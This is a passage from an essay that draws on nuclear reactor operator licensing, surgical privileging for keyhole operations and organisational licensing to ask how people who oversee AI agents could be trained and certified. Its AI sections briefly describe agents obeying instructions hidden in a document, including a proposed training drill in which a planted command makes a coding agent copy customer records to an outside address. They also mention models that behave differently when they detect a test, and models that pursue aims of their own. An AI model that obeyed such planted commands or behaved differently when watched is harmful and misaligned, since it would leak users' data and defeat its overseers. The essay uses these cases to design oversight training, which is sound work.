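Engineers had also started to study how reactors fail. Argonne National Laboratory deliberately set off a power surge that melted part of the core of BORAX-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho. The test confirmed that steam forming in the water would slow the reaction. Any company that wanted to build a reactor had to submit a report on anything that might release radioactive material. These analyses had large gaps, and Mazuzan and Walker report that AEC officials readily admitted having no rules of thumb for judging a reactor's hazards. Operators could still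 learn from the analyses which conditions to prevent.

Atomics International's *Training of Consumers Public Power District Personnel* (1963) describes how the company trained a utility's staff to run the reactor it had built at Hallam, Nebraska. Most of the staff knew only conventional power stations, and the company assumed that each had taken one algebra course at school. The first programme gave operators and technicians 880 hours of instruction, including 80 on a small training reactor and 200 at the Sodium Reactor Experiment, a working reactor in California. A second programme used more than 30 instructors, each an expert in one subject. Thirty of the utility's people and 22 of the builder's obtained licences. The crew could qualify on a reactor that had barely run, but they had other reactors to practise on and the designers to teach them.

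The nearest equivalent in AI to Hallam's designers is the staff of the companies that develop the models. They work with new agents before anyone else does, as Tianyi Peng did at Anthropic, and can watch them fail in private. But the staff may not understand those failures as well as Hallam's designers understood a sodium pump.

### The cold licence

A new reactor needs qualified operators before anyone loads its fuel. Candidates can't operate the plant yet, so they take what the industry calls a cold examination. Those who apply after the reactor has started take a hot examination.

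Denton (1979), in *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs*, told the NRC's commissioners that more than half of the operators had little or no nuclear experience when their employers picked them. Their training usually began two years before fuel loading. It started with 12 weeks of basic courses, during which each trainee started up a training or research reactor ten times, followed by six weeks of lectures on the design of their own plant. Trainees then spent at least four months watching a working plant and practising on a simulator, and about a year on site, where they wrote procedures and tested equipment as the builders finished it.

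The nuclear industry still needs substitutes for experience. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Template for an Industry Training Program Description* (2009), an NRC-approved plan from the industry's trade association, requires each crew at a new plant to have more than six years of combined nuclear experience during the first year of operation. It gives each kind of experience a weight and, in most cases, a maximum credit. The table shows some examples.

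| Kind of experience | Weight | Maximum credit |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed operator at the same type of reactor | 1.00 | No limit |
| Reactor operator in the Navy | 0.50 | 36 months |
| Simulator of the plant itself | 5.00 | 12 months |
| Testing the plant before it operates | 0.75 | 12 months |
| Classroom training for the licence | 0.25 | 9 months |

Under the plan, a month on the plant's simulator counts as five months of nuclear experience. The plan justifies this with an industry analysis, which found that trainees get through activities in a simulator about 400 times as fast as in a working control room. This is a good reason to use simulators, since they pack rare events into a few weeks. But the five-to-one weight is a judgement, and it can produce odd results. Six people who had each spent ten or eleven weeks on the simulator would be credited with a combined six years of nuclear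 experience, even if none had ever run a nuclear plant.

The plan therefore also requires each crew to include either a senior operator with at least six months in that job or a shift adviser with at least a year's experience as a licensed senior operator at a similar type of plant. The adviser watches the crew and makes recommendations to the shift manager. The industry doesn't fully trust its substitutes for experience, and it has enough veterans that it doesn't have to rely on those substitutes alone.

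Even the simulator may be needed before the plant is finished. According to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, the utility at Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia asked the NRC to approve a simulator for licence examinations while designers were still working on the control room.

Cold licensing is reasonable because new reactors resemble old ones. The NRC keeps catalogues of what operators need to know, and its *Licensing Process for New Reactor Operators* estimates that about 97% of their general fundamentals section applies to new reactors, and that most of the changes concern digital controls. Nobody could give a comparable figure for the next generation of AI agents.

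### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let large amounts of coolant escape from the reactor. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the licensed operators on duty misread the signs and cut its flow to a trickle. They did not cool the core for several hours, and by the time they understood what was happening, the damage was beyond repair.

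The Kemeny Commission, President Carter's inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. It called the operators' training "greatly deficient" and the NRC's training standards "shallow". It found that even the senior operators did not understand the plant deeply enough to deal with such a confusing situation.

Forrest Remick had worked as a reactor operator, trainer and examiner before he became an administrator at Penn State University. As early as 1975, he complained that operator training concentrated on passing examinations and relied too much on memory, and he doubted that the examinations covered what mattered most for safe operation.

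The form of the operating test supports him. As Denton described it a few months after the accident, the examiner stood with the candidate in the control room and named the symptoms of an imaginary incident. The candidate said what he would do and pointed to the controls he would use. This tested whether he knew the procedure for a given set of symptoms. But in a real accident he would have to identify the symptoms himself from instruments that might seem to contradict each other, which the crew at Three Mile Island failed to do.

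The Navy trained its crews more realistically. Its drills, some of them unannounced, combined walking through a procedure with operating the real plant. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), Rickover told Congress that his programme had run for 26 years without a reactor accident. The drills do not deserve all the credit, because the Navy also designed its plants to withstand expected disturbances without immediate action by the operator, selected its people strictly and trained them for a year before their first nuclear ship. Rickover warned against singling out any one element as the key.

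After the accident the NRC raised the pass mark in the written examination from 70% to 80% overall, with at least 70% in each section. It made plants use simulators more in training and required two senior operators on duty instead of one. Each shift also needed a technical adviser with an engineering or science degree, or the equivalent, and special training in accidents.

The new pass mark did the least to address Remick's complaint, since a candidate could reach 80% by memorising more. The simulators addressed it more directly. The technical adviser was there to help with situations the training had missed, and was closer to an overseer than an operator.

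The commissioners could not agree on whether operators needed degrees too. In 1981 Victor Gilinsky wanted to require a bachelor's degree or equivalent for senior operators and shift supervisors, and John Ahearne wanted to require one for ordinary operators as well. The NRC sought advice from a panel of six federal personnel specialists, only one of whom had experience in nuclear plant operations. The panel strongly advised against requiring degrees. It said that few good graduates would want the job, that those who took it might soon leave, and that plants would lose capable operators who had no degree. It also found that graduates did not necessarily perform better in similar jobs with high stress and long periods of monitoring.

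The argument went on until 1989, when the NRC settled for encouraging plants to help their operators get degrees. An AI regulator could easily repeat this dispute, because a computer science degree is simple to check and so tempting to require. But a degree is weak evidence that someone will notice a misbehaving agent at the end of a long shift.

### The systems approach to training

In 1984 the NRC's staff proposed to stop prescribing education and experience and instead require each plant to base its training on what the job involves. The industry resisted because it was building its own scheme for accrediting training programmes. The NRC made this "systems approach to training" compulsory only in 1993, after a court ruled that its policy statements did not satisfy the law.

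The current regulation, the eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987), defines the approach by five elements. The stuck valve can illustrate them, though the details here are invented.

1. Trainers analyse the job systematically. One task on their list is to recognise that a relief valve has stuck open and to close a second valve in the same pipe.
2. They turn the task into a learning objective. After training, an operator should be able to tell a stuck valve from a faulty gauge and close off the leak within five minutes.
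3. They design the training around that objective. Trainees have a class on how pressure and water level behave during a leak, and then simulator sessions in which a valve sticks without warning.
4. They check during the training whether each person has mastered the objective. Anyone who blames the gauge goes back to the simulator.
5. They follow how trained operators do in the real control room, and revise the course. If a crew misreads a leak because of a misleading light, the next simulator session includes that light.

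The licence examination draws partly on the same analysis and partly on sources such as plants' incident reports. The simulator must respond as the real plant would, and its owner has to keep testing that it does.

This greatly reduces the need for experienced operators but doesn't remove it. For a new type of reactor, the NRC wants some of the people who list and rank the required knowledge to have worked at an operating reactor. The fifth step also depends on seeing how people perform in the job, which takes time. But a plant can carry out the first four steps before it opens, which is the main reason to consider the method for AI.

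### Could AI overseers train this way?

To build a drill, an instructor needs a failure they can produce on demand, signs the overseer can see, a correct response, and some idea of how quickly the overseer must act. People who work with AI agents already know a few failures well enough for this. An agent may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document, or delete something it should have left alone. A team of agents may lose track of the state of a project, as happened in Anthropic's early attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem.

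Suppose a company wants to train someone to oversee coding agents. It sets real agents to work on a copy of its software, connected to a database of made-up customers. In some sessions, the instructor hides a command in a document that makes an agent start copying customer records to an outside address. The trainee doesn't know whether or when this will happen. The instructor records how long she takes to notice, how many records the agent has sent by then, and whether she withdraws the agent's access before restarting it. The instructor also runs sessions in which nothing goes wrong, because someone who halts the agents every ten minutes is doing the job badly too.

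Training people to work with AI is easier than training reactor operators in one respect, because exercises can use the actual model. A reactor simulator calculates how the plant would behave, and under Part 55 a simulator that trainees use to practise certain control operations must match the plant's most recent fuel load. When an AI developer releases a new version of its model, the trainer can switch to it the same day.

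Realistic failures are harder to stage. An agent that follows a planted command may leave clearer traces than one that goes wrong by itself, so trainees could learn to spot staged failures rather than real ones. Recordings of real incidents would avoid this, but they can't react when the trainee steps in. Models can also sometimes detect that a situation is artificial and behave differently.

A deeper problem is that AI developers mostly find out how a model fails by testing it or hearing from its users, rather than by analysing the model itself. Reactor engineers can calculate what a leak of a given size will do to the pressure, even if no such leak has ever occurred. The list of AI failures is made up of those people have seen, and there is no theory for estimating how much is missing or whether the list still holds for the next model. It is weakest where an overseer most needs help, for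 example when an agent does poor work that is hard to notice, or when ten agents agree on the same wrong idea.

Existing accounts of AI failure are therefore good enough for some drills but not for a full syllabus. Yet by December 2026 no regulator appeared to have approved a simulator or a set of drills for AI overseers. Faas and colleagues ran marking workshops that put people in an overseer's place, but not to train them. Anthropic's game-building trials are closer to a simulator and could become one with a person in charge and a few planted faults.

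### Failures that nobody foresaw

Three Mile Island seems only partly to support the objection that drills can't prepare people for failures nobody has thought of, and that the worst accidents are surprises. The designers had foreseen that a reactor might lose its coolant, so they gave the plant an emergency cooling system, which worked until the crew throttled it. But the training had not covered how confusing the accident would look from the control room.

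The best reply is to train people to keep the system safe before they know what has gone wrong. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that operators could act on symptoms without first diagnosing the accident. A crew that keeps the core covered with water has time to find out which valve is stuck. An AI overseer could likewise practise one routine until it is automatic: pause the agents, withdraw their access, save the logs and go back to the last state known to be good. This routine is sensible whether the cause is a hidden command, a software bug or a model pursuing some aim of its own.

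An examiner can check whether this kind of training prepares trainees for failures they haven't studied. If the course covers ten kinds of failure, the examination can include two that it left out. A trainee who has only memorised the ten will do much worse on those two. The examiner has to invent the extra failures, so they are surprises only to the trainee.

The routine helps only if stopping is safe. Agents that halt halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors with neither the old system nor the new one, so the deployer has to decide beforehand what a safe stopping point is. The overseer also has to notice that something is wrong. If poor work looks good, she has no reason to start the routine, however well she has practised it.

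The NRC's other remedy for surprises was a technical adviser with a deeper understanding of the reactor. Someone with an engineering degree can often work out from reactor physics why two instruments disagree. An adviser on AI could read the agents' logs and recognise failures seen before. But when a model does something new, even the people who built it may need weeks to find out why, and sometimes they never do.

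## Supervised first cases in the workplace, as hospitals do with new techniques

Hospitals regularly adopt new operations before anyone can list everything that might go wrong. A surgeon does the first few with an experienced colleague watching, and the hospital extends or withdraws its permission depending on how they go. This takes less foresight than writing an examination or a set of drills, because the hospital only has to judge the operations the surgeon performs.

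The best argument for this approach is that skill with something new can be narrow. In *Learning Curves for New Procedures*, Gibbs and Auerbach reviewed studies of keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with a camera and long instruments. Surgeons became proficient at removing gallbladders this way after about 15 to 20 cases. Most of those who later took up a keyhole operation for acid reflux already had the basic skills, yet they needed 25 to 30 cases to become proficient at it. A general certificate in keyhole surgery would therefore have been weak evidence that a surgeon could do the second operation. Results also depended on skilled colleagues and a practised team, which a surgeon can't take to another hospital.

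Skill at operating AI agents may well depend on the system they are working on. An engineer who directs them well on software she has known for years could do badly with a hospital's billing system. Her employer sees her work every day and can withdraw a permission the same day if she does badly, whereas a national examining body would have tested her only once, perhaps with last year's model.

### How a surgeon earns a privilege

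In October 1992, the Society of American Gastrointestinal Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) described how hospitals should grant privileges to surgeons who had finished their training before keyhole surgery became common. Under its *Guidelines for granting of privileges for laparoscopic (peritoneoscopic) general surgery* (1993), an applicant first needed privileges for the open version of the operation and for diagnostic laparoscopy, which means looking inside the abdomen through a thin telescope. She then trained with an experienced surgeon or took a recognised course, and had to complete the whole procedure on an animal to the instructor's satisfaction. Next she assisted a colleague who already held the privilege, and only then operated on patients herself, with a proctor watching.

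A proctor is an experienced surgeon who observes a newcomer's first cases and reports on them. SAGES wanted proctors to answer to the hospital's privileging committee, not to the patient or the newcomer. Proctors were to use criteria the hospital had set beforehand, such as how well the surgeon handled the instruments, chose suitable patients and exposed the anatomy before cutting. SAGES set no number of cases, so proctoring continued until the proctor had seen proficiency and confirmed it in writing. Anyone the committee turned down could appeal.

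The hospital then looks at the newcomer's results. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, formalised this step in the late 2000s as "focused professional practice evaluation". For a limited period or number of cases, the department reviews the surgeon's records and complications more closely than an established colleague's. It can then confirm the privilege, withdraw it or extend the review. SAGES also wanted later renewals to depend on results, further education and enough recent operations.

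Since the proctor was there mainly to report, much of the patient's protection came from the surgeon's ability to switch to the open operation at once, which SAGES called its basic premise. In the Southern Surgeons Club's *A prospective analysis of 1518 laparoscopic cholecystectomies* (1991), surgeons switched in 72 cases, most often because inflammation hid the anatomy. An AI operator has the same protection only if somebody nearby can still do the work by hand. For example, a company that has dismissed its billing clerks cannot send bills once it stops its billing agents.

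### Gallbladder surgery around 1990

Removing a gallbladder used to require a cut of three to six inches and up to a week in hospital. With the keyhole method, patients had three or four half-inch cuts and were often back to normal within a week. The new method was much harder for the surgeon, because she worked from a flat picture on a screen and could no longer feel the tissue with her hands.

Philippe Mouret removed a gallbladder by laparoscopy in Lyon in March 1987, after some 8,000 earlier laparoscopies. At each step he decided that he could go a little further before opening the abdomen. *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”* (Tang, 2020) reports that Mouret doubted whether such acrobatics could be taught. Eddie Reddick and Douglas Olsen, who started in Nashville in 1988, had little experience of laparoscopy. Their hospital gave them privileges for laparoscopy, and they already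 had privileges to remove gallbladders. Olsen told Tang that they "just put them together", so nobody at the hospital had to decide whether the combination was a new operation.

Other employers could easily leave the same gap with AI. An employee who is allowed to use a coding agent and to edit the customer database will assume that she can let the agent edit the database, unless a written rule forbids it.

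Surgeons can also avoid a hospital's control over a new technique by operating elsewhere. Barry McKernan and William Saye expected their hospital in Georgia to refuse, so they bought $20,000 of instruments with their own money and operated at an independent surgical centre.

After videos of laparoscopic gallbladder removal caused a sensation at two surgeons' meetings in 1989, demand for training was enormous. Olsen recalled that for every metal clip that closed properly, four or five went flying across the abdomen, and that he and his colleagues had edited those failures out of the videos. Surgeons paid $3,000 for two days in Nashville. On various courses they practised by picking seeds out of cantaloupes, skinning pieces of chicken and operating on pigs. The instrument maker U.S. Surgical offered to support 90 courses in 18 months, and its sales staff recruited the doctors. According to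 *Diffusion of laparoscopic cholecystectomy among general surgeons in the United States* (1995), 81% of surgeons in a national sample had adopted the operation by early 1992.

One instructor told his class that anyone who had scheduled a first case for the following week should cancel it. But in a survey Tang cites of surgeons who had started using the technique by the end of March 1990, 35% did their first case without ever having assisted a more experienced colleague, and 58% did it without a more experienced surgeon assisting them.

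The American College of Surgeons' *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* (2021) quotes a March 1990 editorial that predicted catastrophic complications without restraint and proper training. An American Medical Association assessment, *Laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (1991), found hardly any published complication rates, but 35 of its 40 panellists still stressed practice on animals followed by supervision from an expert. This is encouraging for AI, because it suggests that specialists can agree on how people should start using a technique well before they know how dangerous it is.

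But the societies could only advise, and hospitals had reasons to ignore the advice. The first surgeon in a town to offer the operation could expect nearly all the gallbladder patients for a while. The committees that granted privileges often included the very doctors who wanted to start, or their close colleagues.

### What the learning curve looked like

Surgeons worried most about injuring the main bile duct, which is easy to mistake for the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. Tang quotes a 1993 consensus statement from the National Institutes of Health that put the rate of this injury at up to 1 in 200 for keyhole surgery, compared with 1 in 500 for open surgery.

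In *The learning curve for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Moore and Bennett (1995) studied 8,839 operations by 55 members of the Southern Surgeons Club. Thirteen of the surgeons had caused 15 bile duct injuries between them. In their regression, only a surgeon's experience with the operation had a significant effect on the risk of injury. They estimated this risk at 1.7% in a surgeon's first case and 0.17% in the fiftieth. They reported that 90% of the injuries fell within a surgeon's first 30 cases. Gibbs and Auerbach describe that figure as a prediction, which is plausible because 90% of 15 is not a whole number.

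Fifteen injuries are too few to determine the exact shape of the curve. Other figures show the same trend, but the first two rows of the table are not independent because both come from the same club.

| Source of the figures | Bile duct injuries in early cases | In later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Surgeons Club, 1991 | 2.2% in each group's first 13 cases | 0.1% |
| Moore and Bennett (model) | 1.7% in the first case | 0.17% in the fiftieth |
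| Belgian survey cited by Gibbs and Auerbach | 1.3% before 50 cases | 0.35% afterwards |

The Belgian survey also found that surgeons who had done more than 100 cases still caused injuries, so experience did not remove the problem. Gibbs and Auerbach suggest that part of the problem comes from what surgeons can see through the camera.

These rates make it hard to judge a newcomer by counting injuries. A surgeon who never improved and kept a risk of 1.7% per case would still get through ten proctored operations without a bile duct injury about 84% of the time, and through fifty about 42% of the time. Researchers saw the danger of early cases only when they pooled the results of dozens of surgeons. To stop one bad surgeon, a proctor has to notice that she is about to cut something she hasn't properly identified, so he must know what a safe dissection looks like.

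Supervision seemed to help. Gibbs and Auerbach describe a Japanese study in which eight surgeons did ten supervised operations during training, while eight others had only two observed training sessions. Over the 21 months after training, the first group had major complications in 0.5% of cases and the second in 2%. The study covered only 16 surgeons, who reported their own complications by questionnaire, so I'd treat the size of the difference as a rough guide. The study is still more direct evidence than most professions have for their training rules.

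### New York sets a minimum

By March 1992, hospitals in New York State had reported 128 incidents with the operation since the autumn of 1990, including six deaths. Later accounts give different death counts. Tang describes a 66-year-old woman who bled to death after a surgeon punctured her aorta. He had learned the technique in a one-day seminar. In another case, the hospital did not set its requirements for who could perform the operation until five months after a patient was injured.

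Bernard and Hartman (1993), in *Complications After Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, estimated that serious injuries might be about 15 times as frequent in laparoscopic as in open surgery. This estimate is far above the national figures for bile duct injuries alone, and it relies on incidents that hospitals chose or remembered to report. Bernard and Hartman also found that gallbladder operations of all kinds had become 21% more common. An easier operation attracts patients who would otherwise have lived with their gallstones, so the total number of injuries can rise even as each operation gets safer.

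In June 1992 the state health department told hospitals to grant the privilege only to surgeons who had assisted at five of these operations and performed ten more under supervision. Hulka and Levy, in *Teaching and credentialing*, believe that no American state had imposed training guidelines on surgeons before. The president of SAGES called the state's action a "wake-up call" and warned that governments would take over if surgeons did not act responsibly. SAGES approved its stricter guidelines that October.

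Hospitals still decided who could operate, but they could no longer approve a surgeon after only a weekend course. I think the most useful part of the episode for AI is that the state could act on reports of harm from many hospitals and set a rough minimum number of cases, which it could change later. It did not have to write an examination or know exactly how many cases made a surgeon safe.

### Who watched when nobody was an expert

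Some general surgeons asked gynaecologists to assist at their first laparoscopic gallbladder removals. The surgeons knew the gallbladder but were new to the laparoscope, which gynaecologists had used widely since the 1970s for other operations. Together they had most of the skills the operation required. *The laparoscopic learning curve* (Lekawa, Shapiro and colleagues, 1995) reports that at another hospital, two senior surgeons assisted each other through the first 47 cases. Gibbs and Auerbach note that when senior trainees later learned the operation, their complication rate was similar even though their patients were more complicated, which suggests that long experience of open surgery had given the older surgeons little advantage.

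The leaders of SAGES planned a more orderly process, but commercial demand overtook it. Members of their board would learn from the pioneers in France and Nashville, then teach academic surgeons, who would teach everyone else. Meanwhile, John Bagnato performed Mississippi's first keyhole gallbladder removal in December 1989, hoped to be teaching by March, and had reportedly trained 100 surgeons by August.

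For AI, having two people with complementary skills supervise first cases looks more practical than waiting for one expert who has both skills. When a hospital first lets agents work on its billing software, it could pair a clerk who can spot a wrong bill with an engineer who has run agents elsewhere, since neither could supervise the new operator alone.

### Eight hours for a new kind of mammogram

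In the United States, a doctor must normally have read at least 240 mammograms (breast X-rays) under direct supervision within six months before reading them independently, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality standards*, in the text current to July 2026. When an already qualified doctor moves to a new "modality", a different way of making the image, the rule requires only eight hours of training in it, with no test or supervised readings.

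The rule is stricter about lack of practice. Doctors must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. Those who fall short must read under supervision again, either 240 mammograms or enough to bring their total up to 960, whichever is less.

An employer could use both requirements for AI operators, but would have to decide how big a change each new model is. If the model makes the same kinds of mistake in the same kind of output, a short course may be enough. If the operator's job changes, as it did when Anthropic's second formalisation run no longer needed a researcher to direct it, the switch is closer to a new operation, and it makes more sense to start again with supervised cases. An employer may not know which applies until people have used the model for some weeks, so I would start with supervision and shorten it if the first cases go well.

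### How hospitals now handle AI

Hospitals have mostly adopted AI tools without anyone applying for a privilege to use them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of these tools. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) lists recommendations on policies, local validation and monitoring. Local validation means checking that a tool works on the hospital's own patients. This resembles privileging, but the hospital examines the software rather than the doctor. The guidance is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

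The Joint Commission followed it with a voluntary certification, which Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported in June. The law firm Hooper Lundy lists education and training among the areas the certification covers, but notes that it doesn't certify individual AI products or particular uses. The certificate goes to the hospital, so a patient can't use it to judge whether the radiologist on duty is good at catching the software's mistakes.

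Since 2024, the American College of Radiology has run ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for imaging departments. To qualify, a department must have a group in charge of AI, keep an inventory of its algorithms, document how it trains staff and monitor how the tools perform. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, in which departments can compare results. The registry may prove more valuable than the recognition because, as with the surgeons' records, pooled results are more informative than those from any one department.

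Published examples of a hospital granting named clinicians a privilege to use a particular AI tool are hard to find. One reason may be that a surgeon has to ask before starting a new operation, whereas imaging software can begin flagging scans for a whole department at once. Hospitals could create such a privilege, as they commonly do for surgical robots. Even for robots, the role of inexperience is still debated. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) describes evidence that bile duct injuries are more common with the robot than with ordinary keyhole surgery, along with critics' view that this is because surgeons are still learning. In experiments, doctors have followed wrong advice from AI, which gives hospitals a reason to assess the user as well as the tool.

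A different idea is to license the AI itself. In 2025 Eric Bressman and colleagues proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that clinical AI go through something like a doctor's licensing. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House that January, would let AI prescribe drugs where a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. Software is easier to examine than a doctor in one respect, since it can work through thousands of test cases overnight. But a licence would have to lapse or cover fewer uses when the developer changed the model, and it would not settle who is competent to supervise the system.

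In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot that applies something close to proctoring to an AI system. The system, from the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for common medicines. Under the announced terms, doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system may renew without that check. If all 250 are free of serious errors, one can be fairly confident that the true error rate is below about 1.2%. A system that made a serious error once in 500 renewals would still have about a 61% chance of making none in the first 250. Whether this check is strict enough depends on the medicine. It helps that the system only renews drugs a doctor has already chosen, which is a much narrower task than prescribing.

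### Where this could work for frontier AI

A workplace can rely on supervised first cases only if it can count what went wrong, stop before the damage spreads, and let the supervisor refuse permission without harming their career. AI that reads medical images meets these conditions fairly well. Later scans and operations often reveal the right diagnosis, and the radiologist can disregard the software in the meantime.

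Supervised first cases can also work for coding agents, in a company that tests changes on a copy of its software and can reverse them after release. A new operator might run her first ten projects on the copy while an experienced engineer reads the logs, then make small changes to the live system, and get wider access after a review. She would build up cases much faster than a surgeon, perhaps fifty in a fortnight. The company could count the changes it had to reverse and the outages they caused. Security holes are harder to count because some are found only months later, so she shouldn't get full access just because her first fortnight showed no problems.

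Supervised first cases work less well in lending and hiring, because wrong rejections rarely come to light. A supervisor could watch an overseer handle a hundred applications and learn little about her judgement. Planting errors for her to find would help, but it would turn the supervision into an examination.

Supervised first cases are least suitable where even one serious mistake would be unacceptable. A surgeon's error while learning a technique injured one patient, but an operator who gives a wrong instruction to a thousand agents may have done all the damage before her proctor has finished reading the first log. Nobody should learn to run agents on a live power grid this way. Elsewhere, an employer can keep the early cases small by limiting how many agents the newcomer runs, what the agents can spend and which systems they can reach. Careful surgeons similarly chose straightforward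 patients first, which made their early results a weaker guide to how they would do with difficult ones. An AI operator's results on small jobs will be a weaker guide to her performance on large ones for the same reason.

For an organisation with duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, records of supervised cases would be better evidence of an overseer's competence than a certificate of attendance. They would be much weaker evidence if the proctor could not withhold approval. At a company hurrying to release a product, the proctor may report to the manager who promised the release date. SAGES allowed hospitals to bring in outside proctors and had them report to a committee, and AI deployers could do the same. A small firm with only one person who understands agents would have to use an outside proctor.

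Refusing permission is also less effective than it was in surgery. McKernan and Saye needed an operating theatre, an anaesthetist and a willing patient. An employee whose company won't let her run agents can open her own account with a developer the same day and do the work at home if she can copy the files there.

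## Licensing the organisation instead of the person

Organisational licensing would require a company to earn permission to run powerful AI systems, and leave it to choose and train the people who run them. The company decides who can copy its files, how many overseers are on shift and whether they have time to read the logs. An employee who copies those files and runs agents on them at home is breaking rules that only the company can enforce.

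Supporters argue that operating failures usually begin with management. An overseer who approves a disastrous change at the end of a double shift has made a mistake, but someone else scheduled her shifts and probably chose her training.

A regulator can also inspect a company's programme more easily than it can examine thousands of people. Suppose a bank has 500 people overseeing AI agents. An agency that licenses individuals has to test all 500, and perhaps test them again when the bank changes models. An agency that licenses the bank can pick 20 of them at random and ask each to halt a misbehaving system. If 50 of the 500 can't, the sample will include at least one of them about 88% of the time. The inspector can then find out why the training didn't prepare them, which does more good than failing one candidate.

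### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The longest trial of this idea is American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) never stopped licensing individual operators. The plant owners responded to the accident by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise standards. INPO also began to accredit training programmes. According to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*, the accrediting board first met formally in August 1983 and approved five programmes at the Oconee plant.

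Congress had already given the NRC a year from that January to issue regulations or guidance on training. When the NRC's staff proposed regulations in February 1984, INPO's retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that they would "end the march to excellence". The industry argued that companies would settle for the government's minimum. It also had a more immediate reason to resist, because eleven plants were within months of applying for operating licences and experienced operators were scarce.

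The commissioners mostly gave way to the industry. In June 1984 they voted 3–2 for most of its proposals on how much experience operators needed. According to the NRC's licensing history, Victor Gilinsky, who dissented, wrote that the industry was "not yet capable of policing its members". In March 1985 the NRC endorsed INPO's accreditation in a policy statement and held back its own training rules for two years.

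By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites, with 610 still to go. It could not fine a company or close a plant, but its president, Zack Pate, promised to name those that missed their deadlines. The owners' insurer also asked for INPO's evaluations as a condition of cover. Insurers could ask the same of companies that run AI agents, if someone produced useful evaluations.

Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes what the publisher calls the "surprising success of self-regulation" in the industry. INPO still works closely with the regulator, the NRC, and helped it prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) on nuclear safety. But the plant owners had unusually good reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and most sold electricity in their own territory, so helping another owner rarely meant helping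 a competitor. AI developers also face the risk that one company's accident could turn the public against them all, but they compete with one another.

### Peach Bottom

Late in 1986, Philadelphia Electric Company hired six engineers from General Electric to make the operators at its Peach Bottom plant more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw on shift and, when that had no effect, went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

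The NRC received their report on 24 March 1987, according to its *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours. The NRC had found that licensed operators and shift supervisors had periodically slept or been otherwise inattentive for at least five months, especially at night, and that managers either knew or should have known.

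The company's own interviews produced worse allegations, including video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep at once. Witnesses also reported seeing shift technical advisers asleep. The NRC had added these advisers after Three Mile Island to help crews in an emergency.

The licensed operators had passed government examinations, which tested their knowledge of a reactor but could not show how they would behave on a night shift. INPO had been worried about their managers for more than two years. It described the history in a confidential letter to the company's board, which Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) forwarded to the NRC. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors had found a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers and supervisors to enforce standards. A year later they put the plant in their lowest category. The NRC also criticised the management,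 and in November 1986 its chairman met the company's chief executive privately to express concern.

The Peach Bottom nuclear plant is good evidence that operating failures can start with management. It also gives reason to doubt organisational oversight, because the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both identified the weak management, yet operators kept sleeping on duty until contractors reported them. An AI regulator that inspects programmes would need a way for employees and contractors to report problems to it directly.

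The company at first treated the trouble as confined to the plant, pointing to the good ratings at Limerick, its other nuclear plant. INPO thought Limerick was the exception and blamed head office. By January 1988 the company had removed shift supervisors, control room operators and the plant manager, but apparently nobody at head office. INPO warned that the operators would conclude they were scapegoats. The board then replaced the company's president and chairman.

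INPO also objected to part of the recovery plan, which added quality inspectors on every shift, several review groups, and more groups to check the reviewers. It thought some of these were necessary but that so many would weaken ordinary managers' responsibility. A company that appoints another overseer after every AI incident could have the same problem, with each overseer assuming that another is watching.

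The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in its history. It also fined 33 present or former operators between $500 and $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The shutdown lasted about two years and cost the company far more, about $250 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, mostly for plant modifications and replacement power. The threat of losing permission to operate is therefore the main strength of an organisational licence. That threat may be hard to carry out, though, because a regulator will hesitate to shut down an AI service that hundreds of hospitals depend on.

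### Guidance that nobody had to follow

The NRC continued to trust INPO with training. In 1988 it reissued its policy statement with minor changes, and the campaign group Public Citizen sued. Wald (1990), writing for a federal appeals court in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that the statement did not satisfy the law, because Congress had told the NRC to establish "instructional requirements" and companies were free to ignore the statement.

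The NRC argued that the statement worked as a requirement in practice, since a company that disregarded it would have to justify itself or face enforcement. But its lawyer conceded that disregarding the statement was not in itself grounds for action. The NRC would have had to show that the plant was unsafe under some other rule. When the NRC and the industry repeated the argument that binding rules would make plants less safe, because companies would treat the minimum as a maximum, the court told them to take it to Congress.

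The NRC's commissioners rejected their staff's first draft of the rule as too prescriptive. The milder rule adopted in 1993 made the systems approach to training an enforceable requirement. INPO kept its role because the NRC accepted its accredited programmes as meeting that requirement.

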